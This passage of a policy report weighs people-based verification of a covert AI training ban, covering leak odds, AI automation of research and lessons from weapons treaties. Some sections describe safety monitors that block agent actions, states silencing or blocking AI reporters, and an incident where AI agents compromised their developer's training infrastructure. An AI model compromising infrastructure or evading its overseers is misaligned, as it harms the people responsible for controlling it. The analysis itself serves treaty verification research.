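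Rewards might do even more to encourage support staff to speak up, because there are more of them and they currently have little reason to. Suppose a project has 170 researchers with a 1 in 2,000 chance each of exposing it in a year, 300 technicians and guards with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and 2,000 builders and suppliers' employees with a 1 in 250,000 chance. The total chance of exposure is about 12 per cent a year, mostly from the researchers. If the builders and suppliers' employees became as likely to speak up as the technicians and guards, it would rise to 27 per cent.

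A public list of declared data centres would be a cheap way to achieve this. An electrician could look up the address of a job and, if it was not listed, report it for a reward without knowing anything about AI. Governments might object to publishing the locations of their most valuable computers, although the largest sites are hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors would also receive mistaken reports. If a million people worldwide built, supplied or ran data centres and one in 1,000 reported a site by mistake each year, inspectors would have 1,000 addresses to check. That would be manageable, because they could dismiss many by checking the official list or a satellite image.

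## Will AI automation of research shrink the human trail?

AI systems now do much of the work that developers used to hire engineers to do. This could weaken verification through people in two ways. A covert programme might need fewer people, leaving fewer who could talk and fewer whose absence would need explaining. Less experienced people might also become able to do expert work, so inspectors would have to track more people. Either effect can happen without the other. If AI replaces beginners but still needs an expert to direct it, teams shrink but the pool of people who could lead a project stays the same. If AI lets a physicist who has never trained a model run a large project, that pool grows even if the project needs as many people as before.

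### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers code that reaches production and that the company can trace to Claude. It is a poor measure of how many people the company needs, because someone still has to ask for the code and check it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

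In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring who does the research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, it either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so its accuracy depends on how well those records reflect who did what.

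OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. By mid-August its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

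### From faster research to smaller teams

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing training data, scores for unreleased models and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI.

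The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, thezvi gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Infobae gives 1.7 for a later model. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

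Employees believe the gain is much larger. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

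The employees and METR could still both be roughly right. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. That happens to be the pace that METR's figures imply for AI alone, since 80 per cent of a doubling is a rise from 1 to 1.8.

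A covert programme might use this gain to cut staff instead of going faster. If progress rose in proportion to labour, a 1.8-fold gain would let about 280 people do the work of 500. But if extra people on a training project get in each other's way, as Luan argues, matching that gain would take much more than 1.8 times the labour. If progress grew with the square root of labour, for instance, it would take about 3.2 times the staff, so around 150 people with AI could do the work of 500. Neither calculation accounts for compute, which limits how many experiments a team can run however many people or agents it has.

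A covert programme might also get less from AI than Anthropic does. The largest gains came from unreleased models, and a secret team could not safely send its code to another company's servers. It would have to run open-weight models on its own chips or use models from a developer its state controlled.

### Evidence that people are still needed

In 2025, agents could not yet complete a research task that good consulting firms could. Schons and colleagues gave agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same three-day trial they had given the firms. The agents all scored between 30 and 40 per cent, far below the best firms. Most wrote usable code for the method, but few ran it to completion. These models are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

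Longer tasks still often need people to step in. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions that staff spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

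Judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, asked Claude to suggest a next step after seeing only the earlier work, and had another copy of Claude judge that suggestion against the researcher's choice. In April 2026, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude therefore seems useful for catching mistakes but is still a poor substitute for a researcher who is choosing well.

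Laboratories are also still hiring. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on a workforce study that Anthropic published in October 2026, the company's technical teams continued to grow, although sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company competing for customers will usually use a productivity gain to build more products, while a covert programme to build one model could use it to employ fewer people.

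### Does AI widen the pool?

Agents are already good at some of the work that used to depend on tacit knowledge. When a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, a job the company says would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An inexperienced team with good agents could therefore solve problems that would once have required help from a veteran.

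More people well beyond the leading laboratories are learning to direct AI agents. In a study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Very few of them could train a frontier model, but they are learning to delegate technical work and check the results, which is a growing part of what researchers at the leading companies do.

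Hiring figures suggest the opposite effect. Beginners made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 and 9 per cent in June 2026. Anthropic says that independence and decision-making now matter more when it hires. It does not claim that AI caused the change, because the company was also growing and reorganising. If other companies do the same, fewer newcomers will learn to train models beside people who have done it. A register of experienced people would then need fewer additions each year and would be easier to keep up to date.

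When Heath asked whether the elite would shrink to a few people orchestrating AI models, Luan said he expected the field to grow. But he also pointed out that everyone's decisions interfere with everyone else's. Agents could therefore make very small teams effective, because they add labor without adding people who make competing design decisions.

For now, AI probably helps experienced people more than novices. Someone who knows what a healthy training run looks like can tell when an agent's confident explanation is wrong, while a novice can't and will waste compute on it. The number of people who can usefully staff a project will therefore probably grow before the number who can lead one.

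### Who would remain

Baker and colleagues argue that even if AI automates research, some people would still know about a violation, including the project's leaders, the people who oversee the AI systems, and data-centre staff. This will probably remain true for many years, but some of these people would be more useful witnesses than others.

The project's leaders, who would know the most about it, would also have the least reason to talk. The officials who ordered it would be guilty of the violation themselves, and the state would choose its lead researchers partly for their loyalty.

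Overseers would be better witnesses because they would see what the AI systems were doing and might be alarmed by it, but there may be few of them. In August 2026, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. According to Mint, the second system passed only about 50 cases a week to humans. If each case took one person a whole day, ten people could handle them all. Checking the quality of the research takes more people, and code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

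A state could use fewer people to oversee its AI agents, but that would be risky. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its own agents had compromised the infrastructure. A secret project with lax supervision might have a similar accident, and if its agents reached an outside network, security staff elsewhere could notice.

Data-centre staff would become a larger share of the people involved, because agents can't replace failed parts or guard the building. Their number might even grow, because agents need chips to run on. OpenAI's heaviest tenth of users each consume more than $7,000 of AI output a day at the prices it charges customers. Twenty researchers working this way would use $140,000 a day, enough to rent about 2,900 H100 chips at $2 an hour. The real number would be lower, since the price includes a profit, but it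 is comparable to the 2,048 chips that would have been enough for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A project that replaces people with agents could therefore be harder to find through its researchers but easier to find through its hardware. Even so, Anthropic thinks training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

The people who remain may also talk to each other less. Anthropic quotes an employee who misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, now that they ask Claude, which is faster and doesn't leave them owing a favour. This would suit a programme manager who wanted to keep researchers from learning about each other's work, and fewer colleagues would notice a strange request or a missing person.

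### AI systems as witnesses

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems themselves might report violations. An agent that worked on a secret training run could have more evidence of it than any single employee, because it might have read the code, the logs and the instructions. Thousands of copies might have the same evidence. If governments required developers to train their models to report treaty violations, a covert programme that used such a model would risk exposure.

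The main weakness of relying on AI agents to report violations is that the violating state would control them. It could train an open-weight model not to report, or run the model in a building with no outside connection. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions before an agent carries them out could just as easily block an attempt to contact inspectors. Such monitors already operate at a large scale. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

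Inspectors would also struggle to interpret a report that did get out. Developers often test models in made-up situations, so an agent might report a violation that was only a test. A hostile government could fake a message from an agent to embarrass a rival. A human defector can answer questions for months and give details about places and people that investigators can check, whereas a transcript is easy to invent. Teaching a model to evade its operators when it disapproves of their work could also make it harder to control in other situations.

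AI agents' records might be more useful for verification than the agents' willingness to report violations. A team of agents leaves a detailed written account of what it tried, which human researchers rarely do. One overseer could take away more evidence on a storage device than a group of scientists could remember. A state could delete the records, but it would then lose its best way to find out why an experiment failed or whether its agents were misbehaving. Inspectors could ask to read a sample of the records at declared sites.

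### Teams of 500, 100 and 20

The table compares three sizes of research team, starting from 500 people, the top of the range for a project that advances the frontier. The chances of exposure come from the leak formula in the Manhattan Project comparison, using the rates for Soviet sources at Los Alamos and defectors from the Soviet bioweapons programme. The last column assumes that the top companies employ 5,000 technical staff, that 500 leave in an ordinary year, and that the project recruits its whole team from these companies in one year.

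| Researchers | Output per person, compared with a team of 500 | Yearly exposure, Los Alamos rate | Yearly exposure, Soviet rate | Rise in departures from top companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Same | 22% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 5 times | 5% | 0.07% | 20% |
| 20 | 25 times | 1% | 0.01% | 4% |

A project with 500 researchers uses AI mostly as an assistant. Verification through people has a reasonable chance of working against such a project if the state's scientists are free to talk, and the researchers' absence would be obvious if they came from known companies. Using the Los Alamos rate, a government that put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent and then heard nothing for a year could lower its estimate to about 16 per cent.

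A team of 100 would need each member to be five times as productive. That is a larger gain than METR's figures support on either conversion above, but well below what Anthropic's employees report. Silence would barely lower a rival's suspicion, from the same 20 per cent to 19. Tracking people would still help if the 100 came from leading companies, because their departures would cluster in a few places and specialities.

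A team of 20 would need a 25-fold productivity gain, and its members would do little except choose goals, approve large experiments and watch for trouble. Anthropic describes a possible future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, a larger gain, but this is a forecast from a company that sells the technology. With a team of 20, even a generous reward would not make leaks likely. For inspectors to have an even chance of learning about the project within a year, each researcher would need about a 1 in 29 chance of exposing it that year.

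Support staff would then matter more than researchers. Suppose a 100,000-chip site needs 300 technicians and guards, each with an illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one of them would expose it that year is about 3 per cent, three times the chance for the 20 researchers at the Los Alamos rate. Protecting and rewarding technicians would be a better use of inspectors' time than interviewing scientists.

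The 20-person project is easiest to detect if it still needs leaders with frontier experience, because people would notice if even ten of Luan's 150 leaders disappeared. If AI has also made that experience unnecessary, the 20 could be capable engineers from anywhere, and leaks and tracking would probably not reveal them. People-based verification is therefore weakest if automation both reduces the number of people a project needs and increases the number who are qualified to work on it.

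### Signs of which is coming

Public evidence is not yet enough to show how far automation will go. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks and other data are insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting indicators more systematically. Expectations differ widely. thezvi writes that, by naive extrapolation, AI systems that build their own successors are less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

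| What to watch | Level in 2026 | What would suggest 100 people | What would suggest 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August | Most of it | Nearly all, with some areas fully autonomous |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI that need human help | More than half | A small minority | Almost none, including on tasks of several weeks |
| Technical staff at leading companies | Still growing at Anthropic | Flat or falling while models improve at the same pace | Companies keep a small core and move the rest to other work |
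| Smallest team that has built a near-frontier model | About 150 | Several teams below 100 | A team of 20 to 30 |

The thresholds are judgements. The last row probably matters most for a treaty, because a small company that came close to the frontier with 25 people would show directly that a covert team of that size was possible, however "leading" a task is defined. Arcee's 66-person project is the nearest case so far, but its model was well behind the frontier.

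To detect the second effect, inspectors should look at who directs the training runs. If people who have never worked at a leading laboratory begin to run large projects successfully, with agents doing the work that used to need veterans, a register of former laboratory staff will miss many of the people it should cover. A renewed rise in beginners' share of technical hiring would be weaker evidence of the same effect.

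Companies currently choose what to publish. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to update its index regularly and bring in independent evaluators. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts to METR's report, saying the details might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Parties to a treaty would face the same conflict, because evidence of how small a secret team could be might also help a state build one. They could let a few inspectors from each side read the full data and publish only an agreed estimate of the minimum team size. The estimate would need frequent revision, because the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

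## How did the spread of expertise shape nuclear, chemical and biological weapons verification?

No major arms treaty has relied mainly on keeping track of experts. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium and enriched uranium, and chemical inspectors visit declared factories. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. In each field the basic knowledge spread too widely for governments to control the weapons by watching the people who understood them. But the skill needed to turn that knowledge into a working weapon spread more slowly, and scholars still disagree about how much protection this gives.

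### How the secrets of the bomb got out

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book about how it had developed the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Smyth recalled in the IAEA's bulletin that President Truman made the final decision to release it. The book sold almost 127,000 copies.

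Groves wanted a clear line between what his former staff could and couldn't discuss. His advisers drew up tests for what to publish. One was whether 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover the same thing within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. In effect, they judged how secret a fact was by the size of the team that could work it out. The Smyth Report therefore explained the physics and outlined the industrial methods, but left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and weapon engineering.

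The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, was useful to the Soviet Union even though it gave only an outline. The Soviet government had a Russian translation typeset by mid-November and printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and spies filled in many of the gaps. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, later said that nothing matters more in such a broad field than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. The report's second edition left out a sentence about an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The Soviet translators compared the editions and kept the sentence, so the deletion probably drew their attention to the problem.

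The Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would get the bomb next, tested how far outsiders could get without classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified publications in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervisors only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

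The physicists completed a design after about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because the problem appealed to them more. Two Livermore reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", which Dobson took to mean an explosion about the size of Hiroshima's.

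The experiment doesn't show that any three physicists could build a bomb, because nobody manufactured the design and the laboratory had chosen people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs for their ability to do independent research. The design was also cheap compared with producing the plutonium. According to the report, the plants would cost an estimated $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. A country could therefore hide its designers fairly easily but would have much more trouble hiding its plutonium plants.

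### Counting nuclear material

In 1946 a US government committee chaired by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspecting nationally owned nuclear plants would not be enough, and proposed that an international body own the uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. The Soviet Union blocked a version of this plan at the United Nations. Meanwhile the Western Allies tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but stolen American designs helped the Soviet Union choose a type of bomb that suited its poorer ore. The leaked designs therefore made controls on material less effective.

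The IAEA, founded in 1957, settled for inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the agency check all their nuclear material. Inspectors start with a plant's opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. If the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have diverted material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Checking material works because every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whoever designs it.

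An auditor can check only the accounts a state presents. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA visited regularly. Expertise had also misled the intelligence agencies. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, they apparently expected Iraq to start from the methods other countries had reached. Iraq instead used an enrichment method from the Manhattan Project. Someone inspecting AI development could make the same mistake by looking only for efficient modern training runs, when a less skilled team might use an older, more wasteful method.

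The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that about 140 states have since brought into force. A state that adopts it must describe its research on producing and processing nuclear fuel, including where it takes place, even if no nuclear material is involved. It must also declare its uranium mines, the workshops that make certain specialised equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal undeclared work.

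The Additional Protocol is probably the nearest precedent for the research limits in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it is much narrower. It requires states to declare research projects and places, but not to list their scientists, and it does not ban any research. It also exempts theoretical and basic research. Dobson and Selden needed only a library and a computer to design a bomb, and an inspector could have read every declaration without learning about their work.

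### Chemical weapons and a worldwide industry

Far too many chemists had relevant skills for a treaty to track them. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, and companies that make pesticides or medicines still employ many people with similar training. A register of everyone who could help make a chemical weapon would include much of the world's chemical industry workforce.

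The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore concentrates on chemicals and factories. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A state may keep only tiny stocks of chemicals in the first schedule, mostly for research and medicine. Companies may make chemicals in the third schedule in bulk, but must declare large-scale production and accept occasional inspections.

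The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks the declarations. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, it has about 100 people to do this. Before the pandemic it carried out around 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible sites. At that rate the average site would be inspected about once every 20 years, although plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. Routine inspections can deter a company that worries about being selected, but a government that hides a small plant has little to fear from them.

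Challenge inspections were meant to deal with hidden plants. Any member country can demand one at any site in another, with as little as 12 hours' warning. The inspected country may cover up sensitive equipment but cannot refuse the inspection. No member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that a country make the accusation, which governments avoid when the suspect has a powerful ally. Syria is a plausible example. It joined the treaty in 2013 under Russian protection, and inspectors spent years finding gaps in its declaration, yet nobody demanded a challenge inspection. Accusers also risk exposing their intelligence sources, and an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty country claim innocence.

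Experts play a small part in this system. Inspectors may interview plant staff, but with a representative of the inspected state present, as the draft AI treaty would also allow. The best-known disclosure by a chemist was made outside the convention. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed that his institute had developed a new kind of nerve agent, now known as Novichok. The Russian authorities arrested him and later dropped the charges. Parties to the convention did not add these agents to the schedules until 2019, the year after someone used one in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England. A whistleblower's accurate report can therefore have little effect for decades if no institution has a duty to follow it up.

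### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

Inspectors have almost nothing to count when they check for biological weapons. Microbes multiply, so a stock record that balances proves little. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, and vaccine makers, hospitals and universities use much the same equipment as a weapons programme would. Defensive research can look identical to offensive research, because scientists may study a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine or to plan an attack. The work can fit into a small building that staff could clean before an inspection.

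The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relied on trust, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. In 1995 the treaty's parties began to negotiate a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would expose American biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. Many other governments thought weak checks would be better than none, since investigators could at least compare a declaration with what they found. The talks collapsed, and the parties have not agreed on a protocol since. In 2022 they set up a working group that could discuss verification.

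The remaining measure is an annual declaration, known as a confidence-building measure, which the parties introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. It covers research laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. For biodefence sites, states are asked for unusually detailed information about staff, including the number of scientists, engineers and technicians, their disciplines, and how many are civilian or military. They are also asked for each site's publication policy and a list of the papers its staff published in the previous year, with their authors.

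An AI agreement could ask laboratories similar questions, which they could answer easily. An inspector could compare the list of papers with the staff numbers and ask what happened to a group that had stopped publishing. But declarations about people are useful only if someone can go and talk to those people. Many governments do not submit the biological declaration, and nobody has the job of checking the ones that arrive. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while tens of thousands of people were working in its secret weapons programme.

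### Does tacit knowledge keep weapons hard to make?

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that by 1967 a few clever newcomers could design a nuclear weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give reasons to think that design is only a small part of making a bomb. Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections, they argue that much of the necessary knowledge is in people rather than documents. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the process rather than copy it.

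In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists described how badly physicists in the 1940s had misjudged the difficulty of building an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

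Dennis adds evidence from countries that started with help. The Soviet Union had stolen plans and still took four years to build a bomb. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. Pakistan reportedly received Chinese blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, but they seem to have done little to speed up its programme. Dennis also reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, only 50 people in the United States had reached that level, fewer than the 150 whom Luan would trust to direct a frontier training run.

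These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The Soviet Union spent much of those four years building an entire industry to produce nuclear material, so the delay doesn't show how much skill it lacked. Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something different from Los Alamos, so their failures show how hard it is to advance a technology rather than to reproduce it. Pakistan is the best case because it reportedly had both a design and the material, but Dennis relies on news reports about a secret transaction. A government that wants one crude weapon needs far less expertise than the 50 designers, who could refine an advanced arsenal.

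The same distinction matters for AI, where reaching a fixed level of capability takes less expertise than advancing the frontier. Dennis similarly concludes that a nuclear weapons programme without tacit knowledge fails more often, costs more and takes longer, but does not necessarily stop. Other governments can use the delay for diplomacy or sanctions.

Tacit knowledge also loses its value as equipment improves. In the 1930s even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in America, hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, to make sure his own cyclotron would work. Today a company can buy an accelerator. Dennis describes a similar change with PCR, the method laboratories use to copy DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later anyone with a little training could use a standard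 machine. Public training software and AI agents could likewise reduce the value of some of the skills that now set experienced AI engineers apart.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is important in biology. She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that a method which worked in one laboratory often failed in another until somebody who had used it came to help. When Soviet managers transferred anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they sent experienced specialists as well as documents, but the plant still took years to succeed. Her other main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists. It failed to make an effective biological weapon in the early 1990s, although it did make the nerve agent that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo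 subway in 1995.

She also argues that secrecy damages the programmes it protects, because the divisions that limited what a Soviet defector could reveal also kept scientists from learning from one another. Secrecy would probably harm an AI project more, since the stages of training depend so heavily on one another. A manager who kept the data team from talking to the engineers might reduce the risk of a leak but also make the model worse.

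Critics reply that biology is becoming less dependent on craft. Companies now sell kits, automated equipment and made-to-order DNA that remove some of the difficulties Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees remembered from the 1970s and 1980s. Some of the programmes she studied were also badly managed, so a better organised one might do much better than they did. Her supporters can answer that a kit makes one step easier but leaves the others as hard as before. Both sides could be right about different stages of the work, and neither can run an experiment to settle the question.

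If skill disappears when people stop using it, a treaty could be designed partly to cause that loss. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament (2023)* counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse. A long halt to frontier AI training would have some of this effect, because fewer and fewer working engineers would have managed a very large run. But the skill would come back faster than in nuclear weapons design, because newcomers to AI research can reach the top of their field much sooner and could start from surviving code and papers.

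### What people contributed to each regime

| Weapon | Scarce item to count | Main check | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Material accounts and inspections, with wider access since 1997 | States declare research projects but not researchers; inspectors sometimes question staff |
| Chemical | No single item, but some listed chemicals have few civilian uses | Declarations and routine inspections; nobody has used challenge inspections | Inspectors interview plant staff with an official present |
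| Biological | None | Annual declarations that nobody verifies | States declare staff numbers and publications; defectors exposed the largest known violation |

When there was nothing else to count, governments turned to people because they had no alternative, so the table does not show that people matter most in those cases. The biological case shows how slowly the evidence can arrive. Nuclear inspectors could ask the best questions because they had the strongest physical evidence, and a scientist's account has to fit the measurements.

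Iraq is a rare test of how well interviews work when a treaty's inspectors badly need them. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview any Iraqi in private, inside or outside Iraq. The following March their head, Hans Blix, reported that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He thought it would be difficult to protect anyone interviewed inside the country from pressure. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Some scientists who refused to talk therefore probably had nothing important to hide, and were afraid of their government or of being misunderstood. Inspectors for an AI treaty would have the same trouble interpreting a researcher's silence.

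Tracking experts has also worked imperfectly. Western governments paid for programmes to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed after 1991, yet Dennis writes that Iran apparently got help from one whom the programmes had missed. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the broader question of where countries like Iran found their nuclear workforce if they weren't hiring unemployed Soviet designers. A country can train its own physicists and engineers, who won't appear on a list of people who worked on another country's weapons. Libya, by contrast, may have lacked the necessary expertise. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently offered it a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anybody there could have used it.

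Staffing an inspectorate with experts would be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for nuclear or chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. Matching those salaries for 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. Former AI inspectors would have rare knowledge of how several rival laboratories work, and many would presumably go to work for one of them.

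### Do AI chips resemble fissile material?

The argument for treating chips in AI verification like plutonium in nuclear verification is that chips are the only essential input an inspector can seal. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs. Specialised chips also far outperform ordinary ones for AI work. In one respect chips are even easier to control than fissile material, because many countries have uranium in the ground and can learn to enrich it, while only a few factories can make the most advanced chips.

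However, inspectors who counted chips would not know how they had been used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Nuclear material also carries physical evidence of past activity. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had probably produced plutonium more often than it had admitted. A chip looks the same after two months on a forbidden run as it does after permitted work. Harack and colleagues therefore propose special monitoring hardware inside data centres. They judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

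The number of chips that matters also keeps changing. For decades, the IAEA has used roughly the same estimates of how much material a first bomb needs. But if the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, 76 chips could match DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 three years later. If it fell tenfold a year, two chips could. Treaty members would have to revise the threshold every year or two, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 are still largely in place.

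A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original and can give copies to anyone, although running many copies still takes a lot of chips. If someone steals enough plutonium for one weapon, they can make only one, and the owner can see that the plutonium is gone. Chip controls therefore have to work before a forbidden training run finishes, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes correct a failure by finding the material and removing it.

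Inspectors also have to account for existing stock. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then spent a long time going through old operating records to work out whether it had declared all the material it had ever made, even though the programme was small and eventually cooperated. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, some through resellers and cloud providers, without keeping records for an inspector. A state could hide a few thousand of them before anyone started to count.

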